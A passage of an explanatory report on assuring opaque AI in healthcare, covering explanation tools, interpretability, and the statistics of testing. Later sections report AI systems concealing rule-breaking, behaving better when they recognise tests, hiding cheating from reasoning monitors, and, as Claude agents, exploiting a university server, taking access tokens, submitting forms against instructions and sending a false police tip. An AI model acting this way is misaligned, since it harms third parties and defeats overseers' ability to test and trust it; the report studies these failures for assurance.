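| Kidney, oxygen, age | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Oxygen, age, kidney | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Oxygen, kidney, age | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 7 | 5 | 6 |

The three values add up to the 18 points that separate her score from the average patient's. Without the kidney disease, her score would be 8 points lower. A doctor who reads the chart might expect it to be only 5 points lower, because SHAP has assigned half of the joint effect of her age and kidney disease to her age.

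SHAP values also describe the model, not the disease. A SHAP chart for the 1990s pneumonia network would presumably have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk of death, which would have been an accurate description of the network but dangerous to use as medical advice.

Three factors give eight combinations to calculate, but 30 give more than a billion, so SHAP software usually estimates the values from a sample. It also has to substitute a value for each factor it leaves out, which can create impossible patients, such as a pregnant man. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, acknowledge that attackers can fool SHAP and report a recommendation to exclude such unrealistic cases from the calculation.

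### The case against relying on them

Babic, Gerke and colleagues made an influential case against these tools in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They point out that the explanation comes from a second algorithm, which learns to imitate the black box's outputs but may not compute them the same way. Doctors who read the explanation may think they understand the model better when they don't, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding". Changing a few pixels of an image can also produce a very different explanation. When something goes wrong, an explanation that only approximates how the model works may mislead investigators about the cause.

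They want regulators to require clinical trials instead, at least for riskier devices. But for decisions about fairness, such as who gets a dialysis machine when there are too few, they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were less accurate.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reached a similar conclusion about decisions for individual patients. They recommend thorough internal and external validation and advise against requiring explainability. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, explanation tools can help people study a model's general behaviour, but a doctor often can't tell whether the explanation for one patient makes sense. For example, a hot spot over the left lung could mean that the network has detected a collapsed lung or the tube inserted to treat one.

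Explanations can be reassuring even when they contain no information. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend post-hoc tools, cite an experiment in which people reported similar trust in a system whether its explanations were real or empty. They also cite a study in which the tools produced plausible explanations for untrained models. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, warns that many of these methods may add uncertainty.

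### Heat maps compared with radiologists

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta and colleagues measured how well seven heat-map methods find what a radiologist would point to. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others independently outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. The researchers compared both the heat maps and the second group's outlines with the first group's outlines.

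Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven tools, but the regions it highlighted overlapped with the first two radiologists' outlines 24% less than the second group's outlines did. The point it highlighted most strongly fell inside the first two radiologists' outlines 29% less often than the point a radiologist chose. It did worst on small or irregular findings, and its overlap for lung lesions was 76% lower than the second group's.

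The network was excellent at recognising when an X-ray contained a medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker (AUC 0.969), but the map's hottest point landed on the device only about 36% of the time. The network may have been using some other clue, or the map may have been wrong about what the network used, and the study could not establish which. A hospital would need to know whether the fault was in the model or the explanation.

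In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) confirmed the gap between saliency maps and radiologists, and also asked the more practical question in the title. They trained two kinds of network on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On the Stanford X-rays that radiologists had also marked, the better network's Grad-CAM maps hit the finding 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

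Depending on the network and site, 47% to 66% of the networks' flags were false alarms. A heat map would be useful if it showed staff which flags to doubt. So the team measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest instead of the background, and checked whether flags were more often correct when the map concentrated more on the chest.

For the better network at NIH, the maps separated correct flags from false ones about as well as a coin toss, with an AUC of 0.484, while the network's own confidence scored 0.646. In Hanoi the maps had some value, at 0.618, but confidence still did better, at 0.685. Keeping only the half of the Hanoi flags with the highest confidence cut the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50.3%.

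Combining the maps with the network's confidence made error detection worse in Hanoi. After accounting for confidence, flags with more concentrated maps had been wrong slightly more often at NIH, but in Hanoi they were wrong less often. An error detector tuned at NIH therefore treated concentrated maps in Hanoi as a sign of error when they indicated the opposite. Chapagai and colleagues also show that in one common design of image network, this kind of map is just the network's score spread over the picture, so it can't provide an independent check on that score.

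Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, and a radiologist looking at the maps might notice faults that it misses. It would take a different kind of experiment to find out whether clinicians do notice such faults.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. They recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 American states. Each clinician reviewed written cases of acute respiratory failure with X-rays and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

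The clinicians first saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three, from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see heat maps as well.

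| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased model, and chance could explain even that. The plausible range for the effect ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heat maps may have helped, but even at the top of that range, clinicians would have been about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

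In this experiment, the explanations showed the bias. For one X-ray, the model was estimating the patient's age, so the map highlighted signs of age, such as bone density, well outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient didn't have. A faithful explanation protects a patient only if the reader recognises a bad reason and is willing to overrule the model.

Other studies are more encouraging. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those who saw only the model's output. The radiologists with heat maps were also more likely to follow good predictions and overrule bad ones. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025), Genc, Ahsen and colleagues asked 4,302 lay people online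 to sort radiology reports into normal and abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. But because these participants were reading text, and were not doctors, the result is weak evidence about doctors looking at images.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations. Heat maps and similar tools often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations that showed similar past cases, or named a medical concept, did better in several studies. The reviewers call this evidence methodologically fragile. Another review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 11 studies in which clinicians' trust corresponded to the AI's actual competence, but three of them also reported over-reliance or related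 biases.

These results may be compatible. A radiologist who knows what a lung lesion looks like can dismiss a map that highlights a rib, and will do better with maps than without them. That benefit doesn't make it safe to give clinicians a badly biased model and rely on the maps to protect patients.

### What the tools are good for

Cinà and colleagues argue that critics of explanation tools have generalised too much from images. Doctors can interpret an entry in a health record, unlike a single pixel. If SHAP shows that a high glucose reading drove a patient's score, and the doctor knows that the sample came from an arm with a sugar drip, she can discount the score. They also argue that developers need not choose between explanations and trials. Because trials are slow and expensive, developers could use explanations to discard an implausible model before anyone tests it on patients.

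Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which post-hoc explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its input. To reduce over-reliance, they suggest making users record their own judgment, or wait thirty seconds, before seeing the model's answer.

The best evidence for explanation tools comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, many researchers reported networks that could detect the disease from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected a problem because all the X-rays of infected patients in the training data came from one source and all the others from another. A network could therefore score well just by recognising the source.

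According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the team trained its own networks in the same way, and their performance fell by half on X-rays from elsewhere. The team then used heat maps and networks that generate altered images to find which features mattered. The models relied partly on the markers that show left and right, the corners of the image and how patients were positioned.

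External tests found that the networks had failed, and the explanation tools helped to show why. DeGrave and colleagues argue that external tests alone are not enough, because a shortcut may also work at the new hospital. For example, if both hospitals use a portable machine for their sickest patients, a network that recognises the machine will pass at both.

The team's method also supports Ghassemi's distinction between a model's general behaviour and one patient's result. Janizek told the Allen School that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that "problems only become clear once you look at many images". A developer or auditor has time to do that, but a doctor treating one patient doesn't. The tools are also better at exposing a fault than at ruling one out. Many maps highlighting the corners of the image are good evidence of a shortcut, but maps that highlight the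 lungs don't show that the network is relying on signs of disease.

Explanations can also put data at risk. Cinà and colleagues note that an explanation may help someone work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A hospital that releases detailed explanations to the public should treat them as another possible leak.

### What researchers can read inside a language model

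Heat maps have a counterpart for text. A tool can delete each sentence of a patient's notes in turn, run the language model again and record how the summary changes. In the earlier example of a summary that left out a fall, the tool might show that deleting the sentence about the fall had no effect, but the consultant would still not know why it had none.

Researchers look at activations, the numbers a network's units produce as it processes a text. At each token, a layer of a large model produces a list h of thousands of activations. The simplest way to read this list is with a probe. A researcher runs the model on examples of two kinds, such as true and false statements, and finds weights w and a constant b for which w·h + b is positive for one kind and negative for the other. The probe can then classify new activations, but only by the distinction the researcher chose to look for.

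Another method breaks the list into a sum of features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. A training program learns millions of these patterns and keeps nearly all the f's at zero for any one token. Researchers label each pattern, or feature, by looking at the texts that activate it. They began to map these combinations of neurons in 2023, and researchers now studying single neurons are trying to do without them.

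Researchers can test a feature's label by changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes to match. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's interpretability team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When the team replaced them with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is stronger evidence than a heat map because the team changed the model's internal activity and correctly predicted the result.

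Explanation tools still miss much of what a model does. In 2024 OpenAI learned 16 million features from GPT-4, then ran the model with its original activations replaced by an approximation built from those features. It performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the features had missed a lot that mattered. Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried. At the time, a person needed a few hours to trace the model's steps on a prompt of a few dozen words, while a ninety-page patient record might contain 35,000 words.

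Tools have improved since then, but Cammarata's recent results on single neurons came from GPT-2 XL, an old and small model. A method that learns its features from ordinary text may also miss hidden functions, because it may have no feature for a trigger phrase that such text never contains.

### Reading activations before a release

Developers have nonetheless started using these methods to check new models. Anthropic rehearsed such a check in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). One team trained a model to exploit known biases in the systems that graded it, and to conceal this. Four other teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model.

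The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. The successful teams had also searched the training data, so their success wasn't due to interpretability alone. A hospital that uses a model through a supplier's website has the same limited access as the fourth team.

Anthropic used interpretability in its pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model often recognised that it was being tested, and it may have behaved well only for that reason. Researchers found internal features linked to this recognition and suppressed them. In some tests, the model then misbehaved more, so testing with prompts alone would have made it look slightly better behaved than it was.

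In April 2026, Anthropic reported that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview had sometimes broken a rule and then covered it up, for example by keeping a forbidden edit out of a file's change history. Features inside the model associated with concealment were active at the time, even when the model's text left its purpose unclear.

In these two assessments, people already had a behaviour to investigate, and the activations helped them understand it. Finding a harmful function that has never appeared in the model's behaviour is much harder. Anthropic also can't tell a customer, based on this work, that nothing else is wrong with the model. An outside evaluator would need access to the activations to check even the findings Anthropic reported.

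### Why written reasoning is incomplete evidence

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this reasoning without special tools, but it may leave out things that affected the answer. The model generates the reasoning in the same way as the answer, and nothing forces it to be complete.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation it performed, even for a simple sum. Anthropic's team found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the total and another computed the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one.

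The reasoning a model writes before it answers can also leave out what led to the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to test questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but could not have told from it that the hint had played a part.

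Written reasoning can still help people catch misbehaviour. In 2025 OpenAI tested an AI monitor on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the model's reasoning and 60% when it could see only the model's actions. But when OpenAI penalised the model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it.

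Google later did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the training by the reasoning would have thought it a success.

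The penalty had partly taught the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Even before the penalty had any effect, the model left about one shortcut in nine unmentioned.

A hospital should therefore ask whether its supplier trains the model on the content of its reasoning. If the reasoning behind a summary refers to an instruction that nobody at the hospital wrote, staff should investigate, but they can conclude much less from reasoning that looks innocent. The hospital also has to protect the reasoning, since it may repeat the patient's diagnoses and be stored in a log that nobody treats as a medical record.

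### How much coverage would count as assurance

The coverage an organisation needs depends on what it wants to establish. Interpretability would help most in the search for hidden functions, where tests on ordinary cases are weakest.

The agency that puts the chance of a hidden function at 1% for a trusted supplier might want to reduce that to 1 in 10,000 before it hands over tax records. Its inspectors would then have to be able to find about 99% of hidden functions, according to the formula in the discussion of the Pentagon's case.

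Auditors could measure their success rate by searching for functions that another team had planted. Finding three out of three would support a rate of only about 37% or more with 95% confidence, because auditors with a 37% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of finding all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Finding ten out of ten would support a rate of at least 74%. To support 99%, they would have to find about 300 in a row, whereas Anthropic's 2025 exercise used one hidden objective.

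Even 300 successes would be weak evidence if the planted functions were easier to find than those a skilled saboteur would build. The inspectors would also need to test models as large as the one the agency wants to buy, and include some with no hidden function, because a method that flagged every model would otherwise pass. They would also have to account for any part of the activations their features failed to reproduce, because a hidden function could depend on it. Published coverage falls far short of this standard, so an agency can't yet treat a clean interpretability report as proof that a model has no hidden function.

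More realistically, the hospital group could use a probe to check every summary for one specific problem, such as the model following an instruction hidden in a patient's notes. With 10 million summaries a year and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, staff would have about 10,000 false alerts to check. At two minutes each, that would take around 330 hours, compared with 330,000 hours for checking every summary. The group would first have to plant such instructions in made-up records and count how many the probe missed. It would have to repeat this test whenever the supplier replaced the model, because a probe fitted to one model's activations may not work on another's.

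## What behavioural testing can and cannot show

Behavioural tests find common failures quickly and cheaply, but they are poor at ruling out rare ones. The arithmetic that would require auditors to find about 300 planted functions in a row applies to every such test, including one that a hospital runs on a model it can reach only through a supplier's website.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of cases, and each failure is independent of the others. It passes any one test with probability 1 − p, so its chance of passing n tests in a row is

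(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, and they rule out anything higher with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

Suppose the hospital group checks 3,000 summaries against the full records and finds that none of them omits a drug allergy. The failure rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or one in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 faulty summaries among the 10 million it produces each year. The real number may be much lower, or even zero, but this test can't show that. At two minutes a check, tighter bounds soon become expensive:

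| Clean tests | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in 10 million summaries | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 100,000 |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If staff found one missing allergy among the 3,000 summaries, they could rule out only failure rates above about one in 630, or nearly 16,000 failures a year.

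Whether 3,000 clean tests are enough depends on what the model replaces. If doctors who skim ninety pages overlook an allergy once in 200 records (an invented figure), the tests already show that the model does better. If the group wants to let the model amend allergy records unsupervised, a possible 10,000 failures a year is far too many.

### What software engineers worked out in 1993

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before large language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that failure rate, testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

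Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, allowed an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use and that testers can run much faster than real time. A summarising tool nearly qualifies, because rented computers could produce 3 million summaries in a few days. But Butler and Finelli also warned that someone has to decide whether each output is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. For the hospital group, checking the summaries accounts for nearly all the cost of testing.

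They also considered two shortcuts that people still propose for AI. One is to fix each failure as it appears and predict the remaining failure rate from the trend. In one program they examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. By that trend, engineers would need to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A team that improves a model's instructions after each bad summary will probably see the same quick gains followed by slow ones. It will also need new records for each round of tests, since passing the cases it has just fixed proves little.

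The other shortcut is to have several systems vote. If three models each omit an allergy in one summary in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two fail on the same record is

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 in a million

This would reduce 10,000 failures a year to about 30. But the calculation assumes that the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli cite an experiment that refuted this assumption for ordinary software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance.

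Language models seem to have the same weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models. In one set of results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Voting is still worth trying, but the hospital group would have to measure how often the vote fails, which brings back the original problem.

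### What evidence from outside the test can add

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much a run without failures tells people about the future. If they start with no opinion about the failure rate, then after n clean cases the chance that the next m cases will also be clean is roughly

n/(n + m)

After a system produces 3,000 clean summaries, there is about an even chance that the next 3,000 will all be clean too. If it produces 10 million summaries in a year, the chance that all of them will be clean is about 0.03%.

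Anyone who claims a failure rate of one in a million after a few thousand tests must therefore be relying mostly on what they believed before the tests began. That belief could be reasonable if it rested on good evidence. Engineers can read the code of ordinary software, and they can prove mathematically that some small programs meet their specifications. Nobody can use either method to show that a large language model never omits an allergy. Opacity weakens testing mainly because the tests, which work as well as they would on any other system, have to provide almost all the evidence.

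If another hospital with similar records had checked 100,000 summaries from the same version of the model and found no missing allergies, the group could add its own 3,000 tests to that total. The bound would fall to 3/103,000, or about 290 failures a year.

Automatic testing can help even more if the group knows what it is looking for. A program can insert a penicillin allergy into 3 million made-up records and search each summary for the word "penicillin". If every summary contains the word and states the allergy correctly, that is strong evidence that the system reports allergies recorded the way the program records them. It is weaker evidence that the system would report an allergy from a scanned letter that says the patient "came out in a rash last time" she took amoxicillin.

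The group could also use a second language model to look for a wider range of errors. If that model detected only 60% of omissions, the bound would become 3/(0.6n), and the group would need 5 million tests instead of 3 million. A larger problem is that the second model might always miss a kind of omission that the first model makes. More tests would not reveal these errors, so people would still have to check some summaries.

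### When the bound stops holding

The 3/n bound describes real use only if the test cases resemble the real ones. Suppose a clinic that uses an unusual template supplies 1% of the group's records. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 from that clinic, and 30 clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10% there. The model could be failing on thousands of the clinic's 100,000 summaries a year. If the group tested 3,000 records from that clinic alone and found no failures, the bound would fall to about 100 summaries a year, but someone would first have to suspect that the template mattered. Distribution shift causes the same problem over time.

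Testers also have to recognise failures. A missing allergy is easy to recognise because the record either contains the allergy or doesn't. It is harder to judge whether a summary makes a patient's chest pain sound less worrying than the notes do, and two good doctors might disagree. Every misleading summary that a tester passes counts as a clean test, so the bound comes out too low.

Test results also apply only while the model stays the same. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored two points higher than its predecessor on the testing firm's overall index. But it scored 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software, because it was more likely to omit key facts. A hospital that upgraded because of the overall score might get a model that omits more key facts. After any version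 change, n resets to zero, although the old tests can be run again.

The bound does not hold if somebody is choosing inputs to cause a failure. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of working at least once in 3,000, so an attacker can use the hospital's formula to work out how many attempts to make. Once an attacker has found wording that works every time, the failure rate on ordinary records is irrelevant. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against malicious prompts. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but when the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Tests on ordinary records can also miss hidden functions that only a trigger phrase activates.

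Claude Opus 4.6, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, can sometimes tell a test from real use. According to the news site Upstox, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. If a model recognised 90% of the hospital's 3,000 tests, only the other 300 would show how it behaves when it thinks the work is real. The upper bound on its failure rate in real use would then rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If it recognised every test, the results would set no bound on that rate.

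A model's ability to recognise tests matters more for some failures than for others. A model that overlooks a line on page 60 will probably overlook it in a test too, but one that breaks rules when it expects no one to notice may behave perfectly in a test it recognises. Anthropic said it still expected to catch important problems in Opus 4.6, because it also used interpretability tools and monitored the model in pilot use. The hospital group could make its tests harder to recognise by mixing them into normal work, with real records and the usual instructions.

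### Measuring how often models guess

None of these limits makes testing useless, and it is particularly good at comparing models on common failures. Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on a wide range of subjects and lets them decline to answer. It then calculates

guessing rate = wrong answers / all questions not answered correctly

A model that always admits ignorance scores 0%, and one that always guesses scores 100%. The firm calls this the hallucination rate. These are its figures from autumn 2026, the older ones from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026):

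| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |

These differences are so large that a small test would reveal most of them. With 200 questions that a model can't answer, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. The firm didn't need access to the models' weights, and nobody could have obtained these numbers by reading the weights.

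The ranking would also surprise anyone who chose a model by its general ability. GPT-6.2 Astra came second on both the firm's overall index and factual knowledge, and was well ahead of Argon overall. But suppose Astra knows 70 answers in 100 and Argon knows 50 (both figures are invented). Astra would give about 18 wrong answers and Argon only two. A doctor who asks for a dose that the record doesn't contain is better off with a model that says it can't find one.

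In October the firm removed public questions from this test, along with questions that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Public questions are a problem because a model may have been trained on the answers. A hospital should likewise keep its own test records away from suppliers.

The guessing rate measures how often models guess on general-knowledge questions, so it doesn't predict how many errors they make when they summarise a record they are given. A hospital could reasonably use the rate to choose which models to test first.

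### Tests of clinical summaries

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested a task much closer to the hospital group's. They had language models write clinical notes from consultation transcripts, using 18 different combinations of instructions and steps. Doctors then compared the notes with the transcripts, sentence by sentence.

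Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 1.47% contained something the transcript didn't support. The notes also left out 3.45% of the transcript sentences that the doctors examined. The doctors thought that 44% of the unsupported statements and about 17% of the omissions could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

At those rates, a 30-sentence summary would have about a one in five chance of containing a serious invention (30 × 1.47% × 44% ≈ 0.19). That is an average over all 18 set-ups, some of which did much better. By changing the instructions, the team reduced serious errors below the rates earlier studies had reported for notes written by people. The method is still sound, but a hospital should repeat the test on its own records, because several of the team worked for Tortus, which sells this kind of software, and the models tested are now out of date.

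People make mistakes in summaries too. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a version of GPT-4 summarise 100 hospital stays. Doctors compared its summaries with those by the patients' own doctors, without knowing which were which. They rated the two about equally for quality, but found an average of 2.9 errors in each of the model's summaries and 1.8 in each of the doctors'. They thought few of the errors in either would cause harm, though the model's were somewhat more likely to.

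This study shows why a hospital should count specific errors as well as asking staff what they think. A reader who saw only the quality ratings would have concluded that the model and the doctors did equally well. The study needed only 100 cases because the errors it counted were so common. A sample that size reveals almost nothing about a mistake that happens once in 10,000 summaries.

### Tests of discretion

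An accurate summary can still reveal something private to the wrong person. A patient's psychiatrist may need to know that she had an abortion at 19, but her physiotherapist probably doesn't. Researchers have therefore begun to test whether models share information only with the people who should have it, which is a separate question from whether they retain records from their training.

In *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) gave models access to made-up emails and notes and had them write messages on a user's behalf. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B, an open model, in about 39%. The models did much better when asked whether sharing the same information would be acceptable. A supplier's demonstration that its model can answer questions about confidentiality is therefore weak evidence of what the model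 will disclose in a letter.

Newer models do better on a single task but still reveal information they should withhold over many tasks. For *CIMemories* (2025), Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues invented people with more than 100 personal facts each, and gave models tasks that required sharing some of the facts but made others inappropriate to share. With one task per person, OpenAI's GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the facts it should have withheld. Over 40 tasks, the share it revealed at least once rose to 9.6%. When the researchers ran every prompt five times, the share reached 25.1%, because the model revealed different facts on different runs.

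Language models pick their words partly at random, so a model that writes a discreet letter from a patient's record one day may reveal private information from the same record the next. The usual way of counting tests can miss this. A hospital should run each test record several times, and count how many patients have had something revealed over a year as well as how many letters contain a leak.

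The simplest way for a hospital to test whether a model leaks patient information is to plant a recognisable fact, such as an invented psychiatric admission, in made-up records. It can then ask the model to write letters to a dentist, an employer and a school, and search them for the fact. Deciding what counts as a leak is harder, since a dentist might need to know about a drug that causes bleeding but not why the patient takes it. Staff would have to settle such questions before the test, or they would be tempted to excuse whatever the model does.

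Withholding information can also make a model less useful. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models that revealed less were often worse at their tasks, because they also withheld facts that the reader needed. A test that counted only leaks would give a perfect score to a model that wrote nothing.

### Testing models that can act

A bad summary does nothing until somebody reads it. An agent, which is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, can cause harm directly, and it takes many steps in which to do so. If an agent takes 50 steps and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong step is

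1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The order of the steps matters too, because opening a file may be harmless until the agent also starts an email to a stranger. There are far more possible sequences than anyone could test.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives the details. In most of the incidents, Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed and found a way round the obstacle instead of stopping.

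In one evaluation, Claude Mythos Preview got an error from a university's public analysis tool. The model found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used that script to read its source code, and found a flaw in the code that let it run commands on the server. It then finished its calculations there. In another evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a settings file that a local government's map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to get public data that normally costs money.

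A tester who marked only the final answer might have passed both runs, because the problem was in how Claude reached it. People who test agents therefore have to examine the steps as well as the result, which makes each test slower to judge and any given sample size harder to reach.

Some of the harm came from the tests themselves. An unreleased model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a different form several times, despite instructions to stop before the final submission, because it expected one more confirmation page. During a task on randomly chosen web pages, Haiku also sent Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved homicide, claiming to remember someone who matched a description, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

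Haiku's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but they didn't mention forms. Anthropic thought the model was producing example content and had not meant to deceive anyone. The department treated the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators. But Haiku sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, a delay the department called "unacceptable". Failures are hard to count if the people running the test can take ten weeks to notice one.

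A model can also mistake real use for a test, and may then do things to real systems that it would otherwise avoid. In September, after more serious incidents, Anthropic reported that Claude had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. In one of those incidents, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public library of Python software. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test causes a different problem, because its test results look too good.

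Anthropic wrote in its October report that these cases had "minimal real-world impact", according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. It also said that, as far as it knew, none involved customers' data. The incidents don't show how often Claude does such things in ordinary use, because the published accounts don't give the number of runs Anthropic searched to find them.

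Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and began to remove training tasks that had rewarded models for getting round restrictions. It also built tools to detect and block such actions. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, these tools blocked all the reported cases. That is weak evidence about future cases, because the engineers already knew what the tools had to catch. Even if the tools had blocked ten out of ten new cases, they might still miss about a quarter of such actions.

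A hospital that wants to test an agent should use a copy of its records system that gives the agent no access to the real one. If the copy breaks, the test should then stop, and the agent will have no live form to fill in instead. Staff could also use the copy to try things they could never risk on patients, such as giving the agent a prescription it can't amend without breaking a rule, and record what it does.

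## Whether models retain and reveal the records they process

If a hospital trains a model on patient records, the model may retain parts of them in its weights, which researchers call memorisation. Researchers can estimate how much a model has retained, and how easily others could extract it, without understanding the weights.

### Why training leaves some records recoverable

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the next token in each document more probable. Thousands of notes contain the phrase "denies chest pain", so no single note has much effect on how well the model predicts it. But other people's notes don't help to predict a patient's nine-digit reference number, so a model that has learned only general patterns will give each digit a probability of about one in ten. Training can improve on that only by storing something about that particular number.

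A single pass over one note may change the weights too little for the model to memorise it, but the changes add up when text is repeated. Doctors often copy text from one visit's note into the next, so a model may be trained on the same sentence about a patient dozens of times. Developers also train on the whole collection more than once. Li, Qian and colleagues, in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), found that larger models memorised more, and that more passes led to more memorisation. Memorisation could also grow early in training, while the model was still getting better at predicting new text. Stopping when that improvement ends, the usual precaution against overfitting, may therefore be too late to protect patients.

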